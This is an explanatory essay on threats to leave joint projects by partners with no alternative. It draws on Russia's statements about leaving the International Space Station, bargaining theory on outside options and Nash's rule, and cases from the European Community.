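# When a partner with no alternative threatens to leave a joint project

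## Exit threats and the argument that a partner with no alternative is bluffing

The International Space Station (ISS) is a crewed laboratory in orbit that the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European countries run together. *Russia Reiterates Plans to Leave ISS After 2024* (2022) reported that Yuri Borisov, the new head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, told President Vladimir Putin in July 2022 that Russia had decided to leave the ISS after 2024 and that a Russian station would take its place. Russia has not built that station. It committed in 2023 to staying on the ISS until 2028, and in July 2026 it agreed to stay through 2030, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026).

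When a partner with nothing to replace a joint project threatens to leave it, as in this episode, the others can believe the threat, offer the partner something to stay, prepare to manage without it, or carry on as before. Many people first think the partner must be bluffing, because leaving would mostly hurt the partner itself. This argument has four premises, but "leaving" can mean several quite different acts, and it helps to separate those acts before setting the premises out.

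### The stages of leaving

An exit threat is a statement that a partner will leave a joint project, made before any binding step to leave. In 2018 President Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO, whose cost-sharing he called unfair. His allies sped up spending increases they had agreed on in 2014, and the United States stayed. This example comes from *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), two political scientists who have compiled a record of exits since 1914. They complain that press reports often count threats and announcements as departures. In their explainer for the site Good Authority, they describe exit as a process with a threat, an announcement, a waiting period, the end of membership and sometimes a return. It would help to add the grievance that comes before the threat and to split the announcement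 into two stages.

| Stage | What the partner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Objects to the terms and uses its vote, money or diplomacy to change them | US objections to how NATO shares its costs |
| Threat | Says that it will leave, or may | Trump on NATO, 2018 |
| Announced decision | Says that it has decided to leave, but notifies nobody | Borisov on the ISS, July 2022 |
| Formal notice | Notifies the other parties in writing, which starts the legal clock | The United States and the Universal Postal Union, 2018 |
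| Departure | Stops being a member on the day the notice takes effect | The United States and UNESCO, 2018 |
| Return | Rejoins, on the old terms or new ones | The United States and UNESCO, 2023 |

An announced decision to leave is still an exit threat, though a firmer one, because nothing yet binds the partner. Formal notice is the written notification that starts the legal notice period for withdrawal. The ISS withdrawal article, reproduced in *Article 28 Withdrawal* from JAXA, the Japanese space agency, lets any partner state leave at any time with at least one year's written notice. The partners must then try to agree on the terms of departure before that year ends. Canada is the only partner for which the article specifies what must be handed over, including drawings, software and spare parts.

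A country can withdraw even a formal notice of exit. Most international organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year before an exit takes effect. The United States used the Universal Postal Union's waiting period to win lower costs, then cancelled its exit before the period ended. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that about half of the countries that do leave later return.

A Kremlin spokesman told the state news agency that Russia had decided to leave the ISS well before Borisov spoke (TASS, *Russia's decision to quit ISS project after 2024 made long ago*). But three days after the meeting with Putin, Borisov said that Russia had not notified its partners (Interfax, *Roscosmos to start withdrawing from ISS project in 2024*, 2022). Without that notice, the decision had no legal effect.

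Leaving also differs from quietly failing to do one's share. In *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Helfer (2005) stresses that exit is public and lawful, whereas a state that breaches a treaty often hides the breach. A partner that has tired of a project can therefore stay in name and do less without notifying the others.

### Withdrawal and non-renewal

Withdrawal ends a commitment that is in force, while non-renewal lets one expire at the end of its term. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in early 2026, so neither side needed to withdraw from it.

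The ISS partners had agreed to operate the station through 2020 and later extended this to 2024. When Borisov spoke, only the United States had committed to a later date, 2030. *Borisov Clarifies Russia's Space Station Plans* (2022) points out that every partner would therefore leave "after 2024" sooner or later, whereas some press reports said Russia would leave in 2024, which would have been much bigger news. Borisov insisted on the same distinction. He also promised to give the year's notice that the agreement requires. Apart from that formal step, Russia could stop supporting the station's operation after 2024 without breaking any commitment about dates.

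While a commitment is in force, a partner stays in by default, and leaving takes a visible step that may damage its reputation for reliability. When the commitment is running out, the partner will be out unless it agrees to an extension. The others then need its signature, and it can set conditions for signing without breaking its word. Borisov's predecessor, Dmitry Rogozin, had done this in June 2022. *Russian space chief* (Isachenkov, 2022), an Associated Press report, recounts him saying that Moscow could join talks on an extension only if Washington lifted its sanctions on the Russian space industry. The renewal in April 2023 required a positive act, and SpaceNews reported that Borisov sent letters telling the heads of the other agencies that his government had agreed.

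### What the partner could have instead

A partner's outside option is the best it can get if it leaves. It could build a replacement, as Russia proposes to do. It could also join or buy something that belongs to others. NASA, for example, expects to lease what it needs on privately owned stations once the ISS is gone. Or it could do without. Helfer's example is North Korea, which was isolated after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

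Some states have left an agreement and still sought to cooperate with others. Iceland withdrew from the international whaling convention in 1992 and set up a rival commission with other pro-whaling states. Several Caribbean states left a human rights treaty and then tried to rejoin it with a reservation about the death penalty, because they wanted the same treaty without the part they disliked.

An independent alternative is narrower. It is an outside option that the partner can run itself and that does the job of the joint project. Leased room on somebody else's station does not qualify because the partner does not run the station. The Russian half of the ISS does not qualify either, since according to NASA's *Partners Extend International Space Station for Benefit of Humanity*, no partner can currently operate the station without the other. A complete Russian station would qualify, but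 its early pieces might not. According to Interfax's *Развертывание первого этапа Российской орбитальной станции запланировано на 2028-32 гг* (2026), the first module is scheduled to launch in 2028 and the core module in 2032. Russian officials have said they plan to assemble the station as part of the Russian segment of the ISS and detach it in 2030.

When people say a partner has "no alternative", they usually mean that it has no independent alternative. It still has an outside option, which is to go without what the project produces. How bad that would be depends on how much the partner still wants it. Borisov said in July 2022 that Russia had already done the "lion's share" of its research on the ISS and expected no further benefit from continuing to 2030. He may have been understating the station's value for effect. If he meant it, a gap of some years between stations would have harmed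 Russian science less than outsiders assumed.

### What an announcement of exit can be

Game theorists call a threat credible when the partner would prefer to carry it out if the others refused its demand. A country that would rather hunt whales outside a convention than stop hunting them inside it can credibly threaten to leave. Credibility therefore depends on the partner's preferences, which the others cannot observe directly and have to infer from what it says and does.

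Many exit threats are cheap talk, meaning that making them carries no penalty for the speaker, so bluffers and serious partners can both do it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Rogozin posted a stream of angry tweets threatening to leave the ISS. These were close to pure cheap talk, but not entirely free of risk, because, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas observe, countries that make empty threats too often stop being believed. A costly signal is an act that a partner with no intention of leaving would find too expensive to imitate. Launching the core of a national station would qualify, but starting design work on it, which Russia had done by July 2022, probably would not.

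A partner that announces its exit may be bluffing, meaning that it intends to stay even if the others refuse all its demands. Strong evidence of a bluff would be that, after a refusal, the partner lets the exit date pass without giving notice and keeps putting money and hardware into the joint project. Observers in 2022 could point to similar conduct by Russia, which had launched a new science module to the ISS less than a year before its announcement and, in the same month as the announcement, signed an agreement to exchange crew seats with NASA through June 2025. Those acts suggest that Russia expected to stay for a while, but they do not settle whether it would leave in, say, 2027.

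The threat may instead be a conditional bargaining move, in which the partner would like to stay on better terms but will leave if it does not get them. While the others are giving way, outsiders cannot tell this from a bluff, because both come with a demand and both stop when the demand is met. Only a refusal reveals the difference, because the bargainer then sends its notice. The United States got the lower postal costs it wanted before its notice to leave the Postal Union took effect, so nobody found out whether it would have left without them.

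Unlike a threat, a plan to leave comes with no demand, and concessions don't change its date. Signs of a plan are money and hardware that arrive on schedule however the talks are going, and formal notice given when the schedule calls for it. Borisov described his decision as a plan of this kind, denying that it was political and saying that Russia would end its work on the ISS in step with the start of work on its new station. Such a plan is delayed whenever the replacement is delayed, so a missed departure date is weak evidence of a bluff.

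Finally, an undecided partner may announce an exit to keep its choice open, so that it is neither tied in nor caught unprepared. Helfer likens exit clauses to an insurance policy against a bargain that turns out badly, and a vague announcement can give some of the same protection. Such a partner would probably set no fixed date, cite conditions that neither side controls, agree to short extensions and take no binding step in either direction. It would change its mind in response to news, whereas a bargainer would respond to offers. Borisov said that the timing would depend on the state of the station, where equipment failures and microcracks were becoming more frequent. Russia's extension to 2028, when the others had chosen 2030, also fits this explanation, though a partner holding out for better terms might have done the same.

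A government can move between these positions. Rogozin attached a demand in June 2022, and a month later Borisov denied any such motive. Isachenkov notes that the announcement still added to speculation that Moscow was seeking relief from sanctions.

### The argument

People who would ignore a threat to leave from a partner who has no alternative conclude that it is a bluff without waiting to see what the partner does.

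1. Outside the project the partner would be worse off than inside.
2. A partner does not do what leaves it worse off.
3. The other partners know premises 1 and 2 to be true.
4. A threat known to be empty wins nothing.

Therefore the other partners can ignore the threat.

In premise 1, "inside" has to mean inside on the present terms, with the demand refused. Premises 1 and 2 then imply that the partner will stay whatever answer it gets, so the threat is empty. By premise 3, the others can know this, and by premise 4, the partner gains nothing from having made the threat.

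Partners who ignore a threat to leave make no concessions, and they also don't hedge by spending money to rely less on the partner making the threat. In 2022, NASA planned to use three Russian Progress cargo craft to bring down the ISS at the end of its life. Paying for its own way to do this, in case Russia left early, would have been a hedge. If a partner with no alternative is bluffing, as this argument holds, that money would have been wasted.

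If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows, so the dispute is over the premises. Premise 1 is false if the partner would be better off without the project than staying on the present terms. Premise 2 is false if the people who decide on an exit would not suffer its consequences, or if they would rather take a loss than lose face. Premise 3 is false if only the partner knows how badly off it would be outside the project. Premise 4 is false if other members use even an empty threat as an opportunity to make changes they already wanted, or if voters at home reward the speaker for making the threat.

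## What bargaining theory says about a threat to leave for something worse

Economists have proved a version of the argument that a partner with no alternative is bluffing. They call it the outside option principle. If a bargainer would get less by leaving than by staying, its freedom to leave has no effect on the deal. The proof assumes that both sides know what the bargainer would get by leaving. Without that assumption, it can make sense to give in to a threat that is probably a bluff.

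### The outside option principle

The principle builds on a model of haggling that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two bargainers have to divide a sum S. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. Whoever refuses makes the next proposal after a delay, and this can go on forever. Both dislike waiting, so a sum received one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same sum today. If they never agree, both get nothing.

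In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain that a proposer offers just enough that the other bargainer gains nothing by refusing. Call the total to be divided S and the proposer's share x. A bargainer who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth δx today. The proposer therefore offers δx and keeps the rest, so x = S − δx, which gives x = S/(1 + δ). If S is 100 and δ is 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6 and the other gets 47.4. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and both shares approach 50, but if one bargainer is less patient than the other, it gets less than half. Rubinstein showed that this is the only possible outcome if both bargainers disregard threats that the other would not want to carry out.

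Now suppose that one bargainer can leave after refusing an offer and collect an amount w elsewhere. In a joint project, w is the value of that partner's outside option. After a refusal it can go on haggling, which is worth about 50, or it can leave. If w is 30, it will go on haggling. The other side knows this and has no reason to offer more than before. If w is 60, the partner will leave unless it gets at least 60, so the other side offers 60 and nothing on top. With equally patient partners, short rounds and nothing for the other side to leave for, the rule is:

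share of the partner with the option = the larger of S/2 and w

If w is greater than S, no deal can match it and the partner leaves.

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates this with the sale of a house. The seller would accept £50,000, the buyer would pay up to £70,000, and without other offers, they would agree on £60,000. A second buyer then makes the seller a fixed offer of £59,000. This does not raise the price, because the first buyer knows that the seller would rather sell to him for £60,000. A fixed offer of £62,000 would raise the price to £62,000.

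The principle also helps partners with no alternative, because if a poor outside option doesn't affect the deal, a terrible one doesn't either. In another of Muthoo's examples, a corrupt policeman catches a thief with a million dollars. They split the money equally, however long a prison sentence the thief would face, because the policeman gets nothing if he reports the thief and so won't do it. Similarly, the other members of a joint project cannot get better terms from a partner with no alternative by threatening to end the project, if ending it would hurt them too.

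### Nash's rule

An older rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, treats outside options differently. Bargainers start from what each would have without an agreement, which Nash called the status quo and later writers call the disagreement point. They then divide what the agreement adds, equally if both value money in the same way. Suppose a project is worth S and one partner has an outside option worth w. If that option is the partner's disagreement point and the other side has nothing, the partner with the option gets w + (S − w)/2.

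The two rules give these results when S is 100 and the other side's option is worth 0:

| Value of leaving (w) | Share under the outside option principle | Share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 50 | 30 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |

A value of −40 means that leaving would make the partner worse off than an endless deadlock would, perhaps because it would have to write off equipment. Under Nash's rule, each improvement in a partner's alternative raises its share by half as much, even when the alternative is much worse than the deal. A partner with an alternative worth 30 gets 15 more than a partner with one worth nothing, so the alternative matters even though neither partner would leave.

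### When each rule fits

The right rule depends on how the project would end if the partners failed to agree. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared two reasons for settling, impatience and the fear that talks will break down. The later survey by Binmore and colleagues separates three kinds of failure. A bargainer may walk out by choice, an outside event may end the talks, or the deadlock may go on forever.

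Under the outside option principle, what a partner would get by walking out counts only if it is better than the deal. But the disagreement point does include what a partner would get if an outside event ended the project, because that can happen without anyone choosing it. For example, a launch accident or a parliamentary vote could end a joint project while the partners are still negotiating. A partner with a poor alternative has less to fear from such an event than a partner with none.

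Many disputes involve both motives. The survey gives the disagreement point as λb/(λ + ρ), where b is what the partner gets after a breakdown, λ is the rate at which breakdowns happen and ρ measures impatience. If λ and ρ are equal, the disagreement point is half of b. So if b is 30 and the other side gets nothing after a breakdown, the partner starts from 15 and ends with 57.5, halfway between the 50 and the 65 in the table.

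Withdrawal is a partner's own choice, so the outside option principle is the natural guide to a threat to withdraw. When a commitment is about to expire, however, everybody is left with their outside options if they fail to agree. A poor alternative should therefore matter more in talks about an extension than in response to a threat to withdraw.

A partner can also refuse to agree without leaving. Muthoo calls what it gets during the dispute its inside option. In his example of a married couple, each spouse's outside option is what they would have after a divorce, and their inside option is what they get from staying married and not cooperating. If divorce is unattractive to both, the spouse who suffers less from the quarrelling gets the better deal. If one of them would do well after a divorce, the inside options no longer affect the deal.

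The same reasoning applies to wage talks during a strike. According to the survey, the disagreement point there is what each side receives while the strike lasts. Suppose a joint project yields 100 a year when everybody cooperates, but during a dispute one partner still gets 30 a year from it and the others get nothing. Nash's rule then gives that partner 65 a year, even if it would have nothing after leaving. A partner with no alternative may therefore do better by stalling than by threatening to leave, as long as it can keep using the project.

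### How fragile the result is

The outside option principle depends on details that few real negotiations settle clearly. In the standard model, a bargainer can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. In 1987 the economist Avner Shaked let a bargainer leave after the other side had refused its own offer, as can happen in deals made by telephone. The bargainer can then present an offer as final. Shaked found some equilibria in which the other side believes this and others in which it does not. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so the theory permits both outcomes. Binmore and colleagues were also worried that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, using a somewhat different model, had reached very different conclusions about outside options.

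Most large joint projects have more than two members, and the number of partners also affects the predicted outcome. In another of Shaked's examples in the survey, any division of the sum can be an equilibrium when three bargainers must all agree and are patient enough.

Rubinstein's model also leaves out what happens outside the talks. As *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* points out, its bargainers deal with each other only in the bargain itself, and their payoffs depend only on the agreement they reach. Partners who run a laboratory or a reactor together deal with each other every day, and can reward or punish each other outside the talks.

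### Laboratory tests

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two rules against each other. They thought economists had been naive to treat outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. Their own analysis of a bargaining game predicted that an outside option would not change the final deal unless the bargainer would otherwise take it. In the experiment, that prediction did well compared with the conventional use of Nash's rule.

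A later experiment, reported in Kahn and Munighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. It varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that the game would end and who moved first, in every combination. The bargainers often wasted part of what they could have shared. Still, their behaviour tended to differ more between two versions of the game when the theory predicted a larger difference.

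They found that players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and that players who had one seemed to expect this. So a hard demand is weak evidence that a partner has an alternative.

### When the others do not know how serious the partner is

In real disputes, nobody tells the partners the value of w. *The change of tide in political cooperation* (Schneider and Cederman, 1994) models exit threats in this situation. Its subject is the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, where one reluctant government could hold up a treaty that the others wanted.

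In the model, all the governments want closer cooperation, but the reluctant member prefers a modest treaty and the others an ambitious one. The reluctant member moves first, and can either accept the ambitious treaty or threaten to leave unless it gets the modest one. If it threatens, the others either concede or insist. If they insist, the member must either leave or back down and lose face with its own voters.

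There are two types of reluctant member. A strong one would find life outside bearable, while a weak one would find it very bad. Only the member knows which type it is. Schneider and Cederman use letters for the payoffs, but the logic is easier to follow with invented numbers that fit their assumptions.

| Outcome | Reluctant member gets | The others get |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts the ambitious treaty at once | 40 | 100 |
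| It threatens, and the others concede the modest treaty | 60 | 80 |
| It threatens, the others insist, and it backs down | 20 | 100 |
| It threatens, the others insist, and it leaves | 30 if strong, 10 if weak | 0 |

Even the strong member gets less by leaving (30) than it would have got by accepting the ambitious treaty at the start (40), so it is threatening to leave for something worse. Yet if the others refuse its demand, it will leave, because it would then get 30 outside and only 20 if it publicly backed down. The weak member will back down, because it would get 20 by doing so and only 10 outside. Premise 1 of the bluff argument is true of both types, but premise 2 is false of the strong one once it has made its threat.

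Muthoo describes the same tactic in general terms. A government that stirs up public opinion against concessions can gain bargaining power by making it harder for itself to back down. The tactic is risky because if two governments both use it, they may reach a stalemate. Binmore and colleagues are more doubtful and agree with the economist Thomas Schelling that such commitments are hard to make in practice.

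In this model, exits happen only because the others cannot tell whether the member is weak or strong. If they could, a weak member would accept the ambitious treaty without making a threat, while a strong one would threaten to leave and the others would concede at once.

### When conceding is rational

Suppose the others think that a member who threatens is strong with probability p. Conceding gives them 80 for certain. Insisting gives them 100 if the member is weak and 0 if it is strong, or 100 × (1 − p) on average. They should therefore concede if p is above 0.2. In general, the threshold is

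(m − l) / (m − e)

where m is what the others get from the ambitious treaty, l what they get from the modest one and e what they get if the member leaves. The numerator is what they give up by conceding, and the denominator is what they lose if they insist and turn out to be wrong. When a concession is cheap and a departure would be costly, even a small chance that the threat is serious justifies giving in.

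Suppose first that 30 out of 100 reluctant members are strong. All 100 threaten to leave because they know that the others will concede, so the 70 who are bluffing succeed along with the 30 who are not. The others are right to concede, because conceding brings them 80, while insisting would bring them 70 on average.

If only 10 out of 100 are strong, the outcome is more mixed. The strong members all threaten. If the others always gave in, all 90 weak members would threaten too, and insisting would then pay. If the others always insisted, no weak member would bluff, so any threat would come from a strong member and insisting would be a mistake. In equilibrium, both sides have to be unpredictable:

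- 50 of the weak members accept the ambitious treaty without a threat.
- 40 weak members and all 10 strong ones threaten to leave.
- The others concede to 25 of these 50 threats, chosen at random.
- After the 25 refusals, 20 members back down and 5 leave.

Four in five threats here are bluffs, but refusing every threat would bring the others no more than conceding to every one. Compared with conceding, refusing leaves them 80 worse off in one case out of five and 20 better off in the other four, so the losses and gains cancel out. Somebody who studied only the refused threats would see the partner back down four times in five, and might mistakenly conclude that the others should refuse every time.

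Schneider and Cederman also found that weak members bluff less when a departure would hurt the others less. If the others' payoff after a departure rose from 0 to 40, only 20 of the 90 weak members would threaten to leave. Five members would still leave, because the strong ones behave as before. Hedging against a departure therefore discourages bluffing but doesn't stop serious partners from leaving.

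When a member loses more by backing down from a threat, bluffing becomes riskier, so the others can insist less often and still deter as many bluffs as before. The strong member then gets its way more often and leaves less often.

### Britain and the European Community in the 1970s

Britain joined the EC in the early 1970s. In the middle of the decade, its prime minister, Harold Wilson, asked for better terms and refused to commit Britain to membership during the talks. On the eve of a Paris summit in December 1974, he said that if the talks failed, Britain would not regard its treaty obligations as binding, and his government would consult the British people on whether to negotiate a withdrawal.

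Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, recalled in his memoirs that he had seen this as a possible threat to leave. The other members did not test whether Wilson was bluffing. They agreed to a deal that was, in Schmidt's words, "by no means cheap for Germany". In Schneider and Cederman's interpretation, the others conceded because they could not be sure that the threat was empty. Wilson's plan to consult the public added to the uncertainty, since even he could not know how the vote would go.

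The case fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Schneider and Cederman draw on what Schmidt and Wilson wrote years later, and Schmidt, having made an expensive concession, had reason to remember the threat as serious. They also assume that Britain would have been worse off outside, without trying to measure by how much. Because the others gave way, nobody found out what Wilson would have done if they had refused.

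Three years later, a British government had less success. France and West Germany were setting up the European Monetary System, an arrangement to steady exchange rates, and Britain was reluctant to join. James Callaghan, who had succeeded Wilson, wrote that there seemed little doubt the two would go ahead without Britain and that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would follow them. Ireland then decided to take part in full, which weakened his position further. Britain stayed out of the exchange rate mechanism, the main part of the scheme, and could not block it. In the model's terms, the others had convinced Callaghan that they would do well enough without Britain.

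The same contrast appears in Schneider and Cederman's list of eight important disputes. In all four cases where a member threatened to leave the EC, including Wilson's renegotiation, the more modest outcome prevailed. In the two where Britain threatened to stay out of one area of cooperation, the other members went ahead with the ambitious plan. This pattern fits the threshold formula, because losing a member would have hurt the others more than leaving it out of one scheme. But Schneider and Cederman chose the eight cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases cannot test it. They say that they were developing a theory and that some of its concepts would be hard to measure.

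A more basic objection is that governments may not be able to hide much from each other. Schneider and Cederman cite the sociologist Peter Evans, who found that leaders misrepresented politics at home less often, and much less successfully, than he had expected. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik thought negotiators from modern democracies could hardly conceal what their countries would accept, even when they were buying weapons. The model probably fits a government that makes decisions in secret better than it fits Britain in 1974.

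The model also treats each dispute as a separate game, so its members cannot lose credibility by threatening too often. Schneider and Cederman suspect that Margaret Thatcher lost credibility this way. In the early 1980s she fought for years over Britain's payments to the EC and won a more favourable settlement. When she later opposed majority voting on common market matters, France and West Germany threatened to leave Britain out of the treaty, and she retreated.

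### Partners who understate their alternatives

A partner that threatens to leave wants the others to think it would manage well outside. In some negotiations, it helps to give the opposite impression. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, studied the stage at which states decide how closely to work together. Close cooperation requires investments that are hard to reverse, such as factories built to export to one partner. These make it harder for a state to leave later, and its partner can use this to demand new terms.

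Some states, which Urpelainen calls vulnerable, would become much more dependent than others. Suppose, using invented figures, close cooperation is worth 100 to two states together. Once they have invested, a collapse would leave the vulnerable state 200 worse off than if they had never started, and the other state 50 worse off. Urpelainen divides the gains by Nash's rule, which here gives the vulnerable state −25 and the other 125. The vulnerable state would refuse to start unless it received at least 25 in compensation.

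If each state knew how dependent the other would become, the less vulnerable one would pay the other and both would accept the arrangement. But each state knows this only about itself, and a state that is not vulnerable gains by pretending that it is. The lie saves it a payment of 25 if its partner is vulnerable and earns it 25 if its partner is equally secure. Claims of vulnerability therefore become uninformative, and Urpelainen finds that simple talks cannot produce close cooperation between unequal states, even when there would be plenty to share.

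This result depends on Nash's rule. Under the outside option principle, each state would get 50, because both would know that neither would choose to leave. A vulnerable state has reason to fear renegotiation only if the cooperation might collapse during the dispute.

Together, the two models suggest that a partner has reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone when the others pay to keep it from leaving, and how badly it would do when they pay to make up for its dependence. The same government could therefore exaggerate its dependence when it joins a project and its alternatives when the agreement comes up for renewal. The others have little reason to believe either claim without a costly signal to support it.

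Urpelainen expects this uncertainty to be greatest when states have little experience of each other. It can also arise between close allies if the project itself changes what one of them could do alone. Between 1983 and 1985, France and West Germany tried to agree on a joint fighter aircraft. West Germany wanted an equal partnership, but France would not grant one without a substantial payment. This was partly because France feared that German industry would learn enough from the project to build and export fighters by itself. Joining would have given West Germany an alternative it did not yet have, and France could not tell beforehand how good that alternative would be.

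## What Russia said about leaving the International Space Station, and what it did

Between 2014 and 2022, senior Russian officials said at least four times that Russia would stop working on the ISS. Russia has not left, and since 2014 it has extended its commitment three times.

| Date | Statement | Russia's commitment at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Rogozin: Russia will refuse to continue after 2020 | To 2020 | Russia and the other partners extended to 2024 |
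| April 2021 | Borisov: the ISS is in poor condition and Russia may build its own station | To 2024 | Russia added two modules to the ISS later that year |
| June 2021 | Rogozin: Russia will leave after 2024 because of US sanctions | To 2024 | As above |
| Spring 2022 | Rogozin: Russia has already decided to leave and will give a year's notice | To 2024 | In June he offered to discuss an extension if Washington lifted sanctions |
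| 26 July 2022 | Borisov: Russia has decided to leave after 2024 | To 2024 | The same day, Russian officials told NASA that they expected to stay until at least 2028 |
| April 2023 | Borisov: Russia will stay until 2028 | To 2024 | Russia stayed, and extended again in 2026 |
| 14 July 2026 | Bakanov: Russia will stay through 2030 | To 2028 | NASA confirmed his account |
| 28 October 2026 | Manturov: the partners are discussing 2032 | Through 2030 | NASA said in November that it was still aiming for 2030 |

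### Rogozin's refusals

In May 2014, two months after Russia annexed Crimea, the partners were planning to run the station until 2020, and the United States wanted to continue until at least 2024. Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, said that Russia would reject the extension. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Could Russia scuttle the International Space Station?*, he was responding to American plans to deny export licences for technology that could help the Russian military. He also said that Russia would stop the United States using Russian engines to launch military satellites, and would suspend 11 sites on its territory that served GPS. Those sites would close for good unless the United States agreed by September to host similar sites for Russia's own navigation system. He attached no such demand or deadline to the refusal to extend the ISS.

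Bodner (2014), in *Russia Retaliates Against U.S. Space Program in Response to Sanctions*, reported that Rogozin had warned two weeks earlier that sanctions on the Russian space industry would have a "boomerang" effect. But the Associated Press (2014) noted that he drew no direct connection between the station and the tensions over Ukraine, though he called the United States an unreliable partner. Rogozin also said Russia wanted to spend the money on more promising space projects after 2020, a reason unrelated to sanctions.

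NASA had reason to worry, because its space shuttle had stopped flying and the United States was paying more than $60 million a seat for astronauts to reach the station on Russian Soyuz craft, the only way to get there. But it played the statement down and said that operations were continuing as normal, according to South China Morning Post's *Nasa plays down threat to space station*. Russia later accepted the 2024 date. *Russia Agrees to Operate ISS Through 2028*, written in April 2023, records that all the partners agreed to it, but not when Russia changed its mind or whether it got anything in return.

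The next round began in April 2021, when Borisov, then a deputy prime minister, said the ISS was not in good condition. TASS recalled that Energia, which is in charge of Russia's crewed spacecraft, received orders to prepare the first module of a Russian station for launch by 2025. That June Rogozin, by then head of Roscosmos, said Russia would leave after 2024 and gave American sanctions as the main reason, according to Live Science's *Russia will withdraw from the ISS as soon as 2025* (2022).

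Russia nevertheless added a laboratory to the ISS that summer and a docking module in November. These additions are weaker evidence that Russia intended to stay than they look, because it had already paid to build both modules, and even a partner that meant to leave in 2025 would have wanted a few years' use from them. The Russian station was still only a proposal. In an interview that Interfax (2021) published in December, an official said that design work would start in 2022 and would lead to a decision on whether to build the station.

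After the invasion of Ukraine, Rogozin's threats became more aggressive. DW's *There'll be space stations in future* (2022) quotes a tweet in which he asked who would stop the ISS from falling on the United States or Europe if the West blocked cooperation. Roscosmos also produced a video in which Russia detached its half of the station and left an American astronaut behind.

His position then changed from month to month. In April 2022 he said that an extension would depend on the situation in Russia and abroad. Around the start of May he told state television, "The decision has been taken already, we're not obliged to talk about it publicly" (The Washington Times, 2022). By June he was offering to discuss an extension in return for relief from sanctions. Either Russia had not decided in May, or it was willing to reverse the decision if sanctions were eased. Sergei Krikalev, who ran crewed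 programmes at Roscosmos, was less certain than he was. He said in Izvestia's *Sergei Krikalyov* (2022) that the ISS had a safety margin and that a decision on how to build its successor might come by 2024.

### The announcement of July 2022

Borisov replaced Rogozin on 15 July 2022, the day Russia and the United States signed their agreement to exchange crew seats. Eleven days later, in a meeting with Putin that the Kremlin published, Borisov said that Russia would meet its obligations to its partners, "but the decision to leave this station after 2024 has been made".

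NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, replied that the agency was not aware of a decision by any partner. In a message that The New Daily (2022) reproduced, a senior NASA official said Roscosmos had not given NASA the notice of intent to withdraw that the agreement between the governments requires. The White House said it was exploring ways to limit the effects if Russia did leave.

Later the same day, Russian officials gave NASA a different message. Kathy Lueders, NASA's head of space operations, told Reuters that Roscosmos expected to remain a partner while it got its own station running, which it planned to do in 2028. "We're not getting any indication at any working level that anything's changed," she said.

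In *Vladimir Solovyov on the progress of the design* (2022), an interview published by Roscosmos, the flight director of the Russian segment and a chief designer at Energia said that Russia had to keep operating the ISS until it had made tangible progress on a replacement. Solovyov warned that if Russia stopped flying crews for several years, it would find it very hard to restore what it had achieved, and he gave the example of Energia-Buran, the abandoned Soviet space shuttle programme.

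Solovyov's interview is better evidence of what Russian engineers wanted than of a retreat by the government. Kluger (2022), in *Russia's Threat to Quit the Space Station Looks Hollow*, took it as a diplomatic way of saying "never mind", which is probably too strong. Solovyov was talking to the magazine *Russian Space*, mostly about the design of the new station, and he never mentioned Borisov's announcement. Kluger dates the publication to the day after the announcement, but the interview is dated 26 July, and Solovyov may well have given it before Borisov spoke.

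Borisov told Putin that Russia would begin to form its own station by the time it left the ISS, but in the interview Solovyov expected the first launch in 2028, and only if the government approved the project by the end of 2022. If Russia had left the ISS at the start of 2025, its crews would have had no station to fly to for at least three years, the kind of gap Solovyov warned against.

By that Friday, Borisov had publicly promised to wait for the new station and said that leaving could take up to two years, Isachenkov reported.

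### The extensions

Japan agreed to the new end date of 2030 in November 2022, and Europe and Canada followed. Russia was the last partner to extend, and it chose 2028. NASA announced this on 27 April 2023, according to *Russia will continue supporting the International Space Station until 2028* (Morris, 2023). Nine months earlier, Borisov had seen no further benefit in continuing to 2030. Now he praised the ISS as the largest and most successful international space project and said he was glad it would continue.

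Dmitry Bakanov, a later head of Roscosmos, met NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, at the Baikonur launch site in July 2026. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reported that Bakanov announced the extension through 2030 on the evening of 14 July. NASA did not issue its own statement at first but confirmed his account. Kommersant's *МКС еще полетает* later described the deal as an agreement in principle.

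The date may move again. On 28 October 2026 Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, told the upper house of parliament that Russia and its partners were discussing a possible extension of the station's operation to 2032. He added that Russia still planned to start launching its own station in 2028, according to Interfax's *Россия обсуждает с партнерами продление эксплуатации МКС до 2032 года*.

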